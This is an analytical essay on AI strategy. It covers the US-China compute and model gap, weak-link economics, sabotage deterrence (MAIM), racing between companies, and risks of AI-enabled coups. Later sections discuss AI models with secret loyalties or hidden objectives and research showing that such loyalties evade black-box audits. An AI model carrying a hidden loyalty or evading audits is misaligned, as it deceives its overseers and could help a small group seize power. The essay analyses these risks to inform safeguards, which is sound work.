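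How much this will widen the gap depends on enforcement and on China's own factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research firm's report from December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese companies can use, including what they rent:

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
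|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent from large US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement against renting and smuggling | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The gap in computing power between the United States and China in 2030 is the same under strict enforcement with fast Chinese progress as under lenient enforcement with slow progress. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei fits the slow-progress scenarios much better. According to the report, the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between strict and lenient enforcement, because the US government fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. In every scenario, the United States still has at least three times as much computing power as China in 2030.

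### How close the models are

This hardware lead has not produced a comparable lead in models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, first place went from OpenAI to Google, back to OpenAI and to Google again between late 2024 and late 2025. More recently, the order has changed within weeks. On 28 October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, at the top of its general index. Three weeks later, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's next model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

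Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind. On 1 September the top four models on the same index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had reached first. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

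Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla used METR's data on time horizons and got about 4.4 months, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The cybersecurity lag matters more than the general one for strategic power, because cyberattacks are the most likely way to turn a short lead in AI into an advantage over other states.

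Even good measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones can mislead if they use old tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so no single set of benchmarks can compare models across several years. Suppose a closed model scores 98% on an old test and an open model scores 96%. The scores look almost equal, but the open model makes twice as many mistakes, and on a harder test the two might score 60% and 30%.

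Usage shows that open models compete for business as well as for places in rankings, which limits what the leaders can charge. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, but that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. In August 2026 Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

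### Why more chips haven't bought a longer lead

The lag is shorter than a rough calculation from training compute would predict. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's capability score. Nine times as much compute (3.2 doublings) would therefore add about 14 points, or a year of progress at the recent pace. But on 1 September the best open model trailed the best closed one by only five points, or about four months.

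One reason is that no country uses all its chips for one model. American companies need a large part of theirs to serve customers, and the rest are divided among several rivals. Another is that Chinese developers work harder to save computing power. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the China researcher Kyle Chan cites Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers. These take a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers but reduce quality somewhat. He says Chinese developers also use distillation.

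These methods may soon work less well. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that American AI companies and the US government were clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. But the owners of the chips have mixed interests. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that American-built data centres also run Chinese models for paying customers. The hardware that gives the United States its advantage therefore also helps its competitors' models spread.

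Rankings also leave out most of the benefit of extra chips, because they compare one copy of each model. A country with ten times the computing power can run about ten times as many copies, a point that RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes by comparing AI systems to virtual employees. The number of copies mattered little when models only answered questions, but it matters much more now that they do research. If doubling research effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example of Jones's equation, nine times the effort makes it about 3.7 times as fast.

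That figure applies only if American companies work as one team. If five of them each had a fifth of the country's chips while China pooled all of its own, each American company would have only 1.8 times China's computing power, and its research would be about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack lists Chinese pooling among the main objections to relying on the American advantage. Public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the leaders' real advantage is probably larger than three or four months.

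### Weak links in the economy

Having the best model and the most chips brings economic power only if the rest of the economy can use them. Charles Jones, the economist behind the equation for research, argued in 2026 that tasks AI can't do will hold back the gains from those it can do. He and Christopher Tonetti develop the idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where they call such tasks "weak links".

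A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an economy consists of ten equally important tasks, and people can't easily use more of one to make up for too little of another. A simple formula for total output is

Y = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + ... + 1/x₁₀)

Here x₁ is the output of the first task, and so on. This is the CES formula with ρ = −1. Every task starts at 1, and AI multiplies the output of each task it can do by 1,000:

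| Tasks AI can do | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 2 times |
| 9 | 9.9 times |
| 10 | 1,000 times |

The formula also gives each task's share of income, which in a competitive market is proportional to 1/x. Once AI does the first task, that task's share falls from 10% to about 0.01%, so adding more AI there brings almost nothing. When AI does nine tasks, the people who do the tenth earn 99% of all income. An AI company could therefore transform most of the economy and still collect little of the gain, unless it had no serious competitors and could charge nearly what people used to charge for the same work.

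The last row of the table shows the main weakness of this argument as a case against explosive growth. Going from nine tasks to ten multiplies output by about a hundred, so a long period of small gains wouldn't rule out an enormous one later. Davidson and colleagues rely on the same point when they reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Weak links are a good reason to expect modest gains while important tasks still need people, but they don't show how long those tasks will need them.

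### How widely people use AI

Surveys of AI use and profit show results similar to those in the upper rows of the table. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

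Because so few workers use AI daily, even large individual gains add little to total output. If the 16% who do each became 30% more productive and everyone else's productivity stayed the same, the workforce would produce about 5% more.

These surveys can't show whether weak links or slow adoption are limiting the gains from AI. Data on firms that already use AI for most of their work would be more informative. If their profits and output grow much faster than other firms', the rest of the economy just needs to catch up, but otherwise weak links are probably the bigger problem. METR's survey of technical workers points towards weak links, because even these heavy users said AI had raised the value of their work much less than its speed.

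In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and institutions change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

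If they are right, a company with a sudden lead in AI would have to wait for hospitals, courts and factories to reorganise before it could earn much from them, and competitors could use that time to catch up. A country that adopts AI quickly might also gain more than one with slightly better models. JPMorganChase describes a rivalry in which the United States is betting on the most capable models and China on adoption, scale and putting AI into physical systems.

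### A company that is its own customer

The adoption surveys are weak evidence against a fast takeoff inside one company, because slow adoption elsewhere needn't slow a company that uses AI to improve AI. Its staff know the technology, its managers can change how they work without asking a regulator, and much of the work is software. In August 2026, agents at OpenAI were already doing three days of work for every day of human work, while most employees elsewhere didn't use AI daily. Acceleration inside one company would be the narrow kind that Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely than a broad one.

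Adoption matters more for later progress, because the company still has to pay for its chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That money comes from customers, or from investors who expect customers later. If customers are slow to appear, the company can keep running AI systems that do research on the chips it already rents, which may be enough for several months of very fast software progress, but it can't keep quadrupling its computing power every year.

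## Rivalry between companies and between states: models and precedents

A rival that falls behind can copy the leader, speed up, sabotage the leader's data centres or propose that both slow down. A leader that stays ahead still has to find a way to use its advantage, which the United States found surprisingly hard when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly

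The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies in the Manhattan Project had given the Soviets the design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one.

The monopoly did little in those four years to restrain the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift. In mid-1948 it had only about 50 bombs, none assembled, and assembling one took 39 people more than two days. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but wouldn't make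 the country surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

AI could give a leader more power than this. A company can copy AI software immediately and use it to improve the next version, whereas bombs were slow to make and didn't help anyone design better ones. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a leader could make four years' progress in about five months. A threat to destroy cities is also hard to believe in a minor dispute. A leader might be much more willing to switch off a rival's military computers if it could do so without killing many people.

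In other ways the AI leader is in a weaker position. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1945, but Russia and China have them now. The American lead over Chinese models is also only months, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

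Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Billions of AI scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories would produce the new weapons in huge numbers. He expects such a lead to be decisive even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and thousands of interceptors would be ready for each missile that survived. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might suffice, perhaps through superhuman hacking alone.

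The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can defeat a large army, but the coalition fought with weapons it had already built and trained with. It also spent about five months moving forces into place and more than five weeks bombing before the ground war began. For a one-year lead in AI to become a 25-year lead in weapons, testing and manufacturing would have to speed up 25-fold along with design. If a new weapon still took two years to build and test, the rival would have equally good AI before the leader could deploy it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show whether better technology could disarm a country that has them.

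*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) also questions why such arguments assume that a government would still control the AI it built if that AI were powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Aschenbrenner worries about control too, which is one reason he wants the United States to have a long lead. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to make its AI safe, but he thinks it would almost certainly keep racing if it were only two months ahead.

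His argument also gives rivals a reason to act early. If Chinese leaders believed a few months could decide everything, they would have little reason to wait and see what the United States did with its lead.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this danger in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage its project. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. The three think such sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

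The threat works only if the chance of successful sabotage is high. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 points and expects to lose 25 if a rival wrecks its project. If p is the chance that the rival stops it in time, the attempt is worth making when

100(1 − p) − 25p > 0

That is true whenever p is below 80%. The rival therefore has to notice the project early, be able to disable it, and convince the leader that it would attack. It also has to convince the leader that it won't attack if the leader holds back, since otherwise holding back gains nothing.

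Noticing the project in time may be the hardest part. Cottier and Bye could only roughly estimate the size of Huawei's data centre from satellite images, which can't show what the chips are doing. An intelligence explosion driven by better software could happen without any new buildings. Spies might do better, but if progress were ten times as fast as it is now, a report that arrived a month late would miss as much progress as now takes ten months.

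It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from routine uses of AI that began years ago to models that build their successors with no human involved. A leader could move along this spectrum in small steps, none of which seemed to justify a war. A rival that set a low threshold would have to attack over something AI companies already do every day, but if it waited too long, the leader might already have AI good enough to defend against the attack.

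Attacking could be extremely dangerous too. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutually assured destruction that relies on preventive sabotage. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to strike first on uncertain evidence. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres far from cities to limit deaths, but the country under attack might still retaliate. Covert sabotage is less risky, but a country with backups and spare chips could recover from it.

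These problems make MAIM unreliable as a way to stop a fast takeoff. It is more believable as a description of what a frightened government might try. Guest (2026) points out that American AI could provoke an attack if rivals merely believed it could overturn the balance of power. Guest suggests that the United States look for credible ways to show that it wouldn't use AI to threaten other countries' survival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a RAND researcher, also favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

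*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, would instead make the threat of sabotage part of an agreement. In the scenario, countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction". They also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would make cheating easier to notice, but governments would have to give up their secrets before they trusted one another.

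### RAND's case for keeping options open

RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, published a strategy paper in 2026 about an "uncertain path to superintelligence". The paper recommends preparing for several possible futures instead of committing to one plan. According to Clark's *Import AI 473*, it compares seven strategies, including American dominance, developing superintelligence jointly with China, a verified worldwide halt, and leaving safety to the market. The most extreme is a last resort in which some people survive in self-sufficient settlements protected from AI.

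The best choice depends on five questions that nobody can answer yet:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and superintelligence coexist? | Building advanced AI is more attractive | Restrict it or find other ways to protect people |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation is possible | Only coercion could restrain AI |
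| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can a country suppress others' AI projects? | It could enforce a halt by threat | Others can continue while it holds back |

RAND therefore wants the United States to fund work now that would be useful in many of these cases, such as AI safety research, better information about who has computing power, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly the "acceleration" strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

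This is sensible advice under so much uncertainty, but some of the options conflict. Preparing to dominate makes it harder for a country to persuade its rivals to cooperate, and opening its data centres to inspectors gives up some of the secrecy that dominance requires. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), avoids part of this conflict. It recommends making the country more resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

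RAND also runs exercises to find out what governments would need in a crisis. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants face an emergency that threatens American security or the economy and is also a possible sign that AI is about to transform the world. They work out what it means in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. A later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), lists the preparations that players thought necessary in 26 games about severe economic disruption.

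Such exercises are good at exposing missing plans, but they are much weaker evidence about whether China would sabotage an American project, because the participants are solving an American problem and don't face the real consequences of a war.

### Why companies race

Companies can't bomb each other's data centres, but they have a similar problem. Suppose two companies would both like to slow down for safety, as long as the other does too. A company that slows down alone loses customers and still faces the danger from its rival's AI. The table gives one company's payoff, and the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern:

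| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Neither company gains by switching alone, whether both are slowing down or both are racing. Either outcome can therefore last, and each company's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better only if p is above two thirds. With four rivals who decide independently and all have to slow down, the company would need to be about 90% sure of each one.

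If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both companies then race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a RAND newsletter reports a study suggesting that the United States and China could be in one. But the payoffs depend on the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that taking into account shared dangers, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create the conditions for cooperation.

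*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop AI and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own fixed rate. If the better AI gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The companies race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, as in the first table.

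Suppose both companies' profits grow by 20% a year when they race, but safety research can keep up with development at only half that speed. Slowing to the safe speed would cut their profit growth to 10% a year, so they would both do better at that speed only if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year. Christiano's estimates for loss of control, at most about 6% a year, are too low to justify slowing down if the companies care only about profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a much lower risk.

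Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If companies can hide new models before releasing them, a company that breaks an agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos Preview shows that this is a realistic problem. Faster safety research helps, because a company that waits for safety to catch up loses less time. But even with very fast safety research, both companies could still race because each expects the other to.

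Better monitoring doesn't always solve the problem either. In an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), neither company can be sure that the other is rational. Each would rather stop second, after checking that its rival has stopped. According to Clark, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Detection that is fast enough helps both to stop, but with very little trust they race until disaster happens.

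In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy the bombs first. The two countries never reached an agreement.

### Attempts at restraint in 2026

By 2026 many people in the AI industry said they wanted to slow down. In July over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. It had more than 1,300 signatures by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The employees' signatures don't commit their companies to anything.

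In September Amodei called for companies to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government was considering whether to make it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

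The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Without them, the signers can't be confident that slowing their own AI development would slow AI as a whole.

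Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

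The delay may cost Anthropic much more than it slows AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for this delay and for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
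| Waiting 14 days with each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days with each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months |

The first figure is so low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, and its staff can still test ideas with the models they already have. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low, but even a delay of a week would be only a sixth of the time Anthropic gave up. A waiting period has a larger effect because it makes every generation of AI take longer to improve the next. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day period, and Amodei wants a law that would start with 60 to 90 days. The estimates for both periods assume that the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff.

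Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a few job candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, the rival almost always becomes much more interested in it. This works best if Anthropic is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks this is a bad trade, because other companies also copy the racing and Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. Five days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether any rival would delay its own training in response.

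How long American companies could slow down also depends on China. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before China caught up. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from an agreement to limit AI.

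The events of 2026 make small, reversible steps by individual companies look likely. A long slowdown by all the leading companies looks unlikely unless governments enforce it, and one that includes China would also need a way to check that neither side was cheating. Clark summarises a research agenda on pacing AI, which suggests that such checks could start with chips. A chip used for one purpose is unavailable for another, so governments can monitor, tax or redirect chips. Algorithms and model parameters are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

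## Seizure of power within a country or a company

Even if no country comes to dominate the others, a few people could use AI to take over their own country. In the past, anyone who wanted to take and hold power needed soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce the wealth that paid for both. AI that could do all their jobs would let a ruler manage without their cooperation.

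### How much refusal has mattered

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals helped turn the public and Congress against Nixon, who resigned within a year. An AI trained to obey the president would have dismissed the prosecutor immediately, so there would have been no resignations in protest to turn people against Nixon.

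Refusal has a mixed record against military coups too. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and roughly as many attempts failed, but it is unclear how many failed because soldiers refused to join. A small group of soldiers can carry out a coup if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the examples of Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten carried out a coup in 1981.

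Whether commanders join a plot to seize power depends partly on who they expect to win. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is only 12%. If they all copy the first commander to decide, the chance is 90%. Plotters therefore gain a lot from making success look certain.

Established democracies almost never have coups, partly because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. A more common danger now is an elected leader who removes the limits on his own power one at a time, according to research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026). Davidson and colleagues list Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples. Officials who refuse orders are less of an obstacle to such a leader, because many of the steps are legal and he can replace anyone who objects. Elections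 can also be a check, and Poland's governing party lost power through one in 2023. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would therefore remove an important check on rulers but not every check.

AI might make a bigger difference after a seizure of power. Even dictators need the support of their armies and allies. A ruler with AI soldiers and workers could ignore strikes and get rid of the people who helped him take over.

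### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that is better than top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No existing AI can do all of this. They identify three risk factors:

1. An institution's AI might openly put one leader's orders first. For example, an army might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first.
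2. AI might have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve an institution but actually works for someone else.
3. A few people might have exclusive access to AI far more capable than everyone else's.

The first two are most dangerous once armies and governments rely heavily on AI, but the third could matter earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to the company's next model to gather power.

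The risk factors can also reinforce one another. If a company replaced its researchers with AI that obeyed only the chief executive, the chief executive could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next model, and no researchers would be left to object.

The main routes to power depend on who is trying to seize it:

| Who | Possible routes | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Ordering military AI to carry out a coup, or replacing officials with obedient AI and gradually removing checks | An automated army or civil service |
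| Military officers | Hacking military AI, or misleading other officers through an AI adviser they all use | Much better hacking ability than the defenders |
| Company leader | Supplying the army with secretly loyal AI, or building weapons in automated factories | A large lead over rivals and auditors |

A head of state would need the fewest new abilities to seize power. He already has legal authority over the army, so he could present a demand for obedient AI as ordinary military discipline. He could also use cheap AI labour to watch opponents and enforce otherwise neglected laws against them.

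### Could a small group keep this secret?

Secrets are easier to keep when fewer people know them. If each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that someone exposes it that year is 87% with 100 people and 10% with five. Today an AI company's best model is hard to hide for long because many of its researchers use it. Even Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release, was public knowledge within months. If AI did all the research, a handful of executives might be the only people who knew how capable the newest model was.

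They would still need an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so the cloud companies would know how many chips each lab was using, though not necessarily what for. An executive could disguise the work as ordinary research for a while.

Secretly building an army would be much harder. Factories need land, materials and electricity, and today they also need workers who might reveal the plan. Davidson and colleagues think a company leader would be more likely to build a huge civilian industry first and later convert it to make weapons. The government would see that industry growing, but a lawsuit to break up a monopoly can take years.

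### Would anyone notice a secret loyalty?

Outside tests can easily miss a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave models of three sizes such a loyalty and tried to detect it with a range of methods that relied only on the models' behaviour. Detection improved when the auditors knew whose interests the model served, but it remained low. Checking the training data, by contrast, reliably found the examples that had created the loyalty.

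An earlier experiment, which Davidson and colleagues cite, had a similar result. Teams with access to the training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors' success therefore depends heavily on what they can inspect, and a company leader with something to hide would have a strong reason to limit their access. Employees who can see the data and code are an important safeguard for the same reason.

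These experiments can't show how well a much more capable AI could hide a loyalty. Auditors would have better AI too, but it might not be good enough if one company were far ahead. If the auditors relied on that company's AI, they might be using a model with the same secret loyalty.

### Is a fast takeoff necessary?

A head of state could use AI to seize power even if AI improved slowly and many companies sold equally good models. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and gradually replacing them with AI that obeyed the head of state would remove that check. Slow change might even attract less opposition, because no single purchase would look like a seizure of power.

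A company leader would need a much larger advantage, and a fast takeoff is the most likely way to get one. Auditors whose AI was a few months behind could then lack years' worth of progress. Lawmakers and voters would also struggle to keep up. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would include 40 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

But armies take years to test and buy new weapons, so a takeoff lasting only months could end before an army had enough robots for anyone to seize control of. The danger would be greatest if a country had already automated much of its army, or if fear of a rival made it rush to do so during the takeoff.

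### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute tested what happens when an AI company, rather than a soldier or official, refuses the government. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

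Amodei explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), arguing that the law hadn't caught up with AI surveillance. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that he also thought AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and lacked the "critical judgment" of trained troops.

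The Pentagon saw this as a private company trying to control military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to use AI for either purpose. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms", and added that Anthropic's limits could endanger troops and critical operations.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

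In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's evidence "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that it had illegally punished a critic. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also kept seeking work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

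On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority found that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing military tasks, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product, especially on behalf of hostile states, not for a company openly enforcing its own terms.

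On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for a final ruling in their court case, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A presidential memo in June had also required AI suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, weakening or changing models that troops depend on.

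Neither side was trying to seize power, but the dispute is useful evidence about contracts between AI companies and governments. Davidson and colleagues considered such contracts an especially promising safeguard, partly because a government can't change the terms by itself. In this case, the government couldn't make Anthropic accept new terms, but it could punish the company and switch to other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal, like the attorney general's in 1973, made the conflict public and brought it before the courts, but didn't stop the government from turning to someone else.

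### Safeguards and their side effects

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that companies train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone create secret loyalties. Independent auditors should be able to inspect models, training data and code, and security rules should apply to senior executives too. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can command enough of it to carry out a coup. When a model is too dangerous to release, legislators, auditors and many employees should still know what it can do.

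A rule that AI must obey the law would be hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when a president, a legislature and the courts might disagree about what the law requires. Soldiers face this problem too, but an AI may have only the information its operators give it, so a plotter could deceive it more easily. Making the AI refuse orders more readily would reduce that danger but could leave an army with weapons that fail to act in a real war.

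Using several suppliers helps only if they are independent. If three companies each provide a third of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one company's AI affects a third of the drones. But if all three use the same AI model to design their drones, one secret loyalty could spread to the whole fleet.

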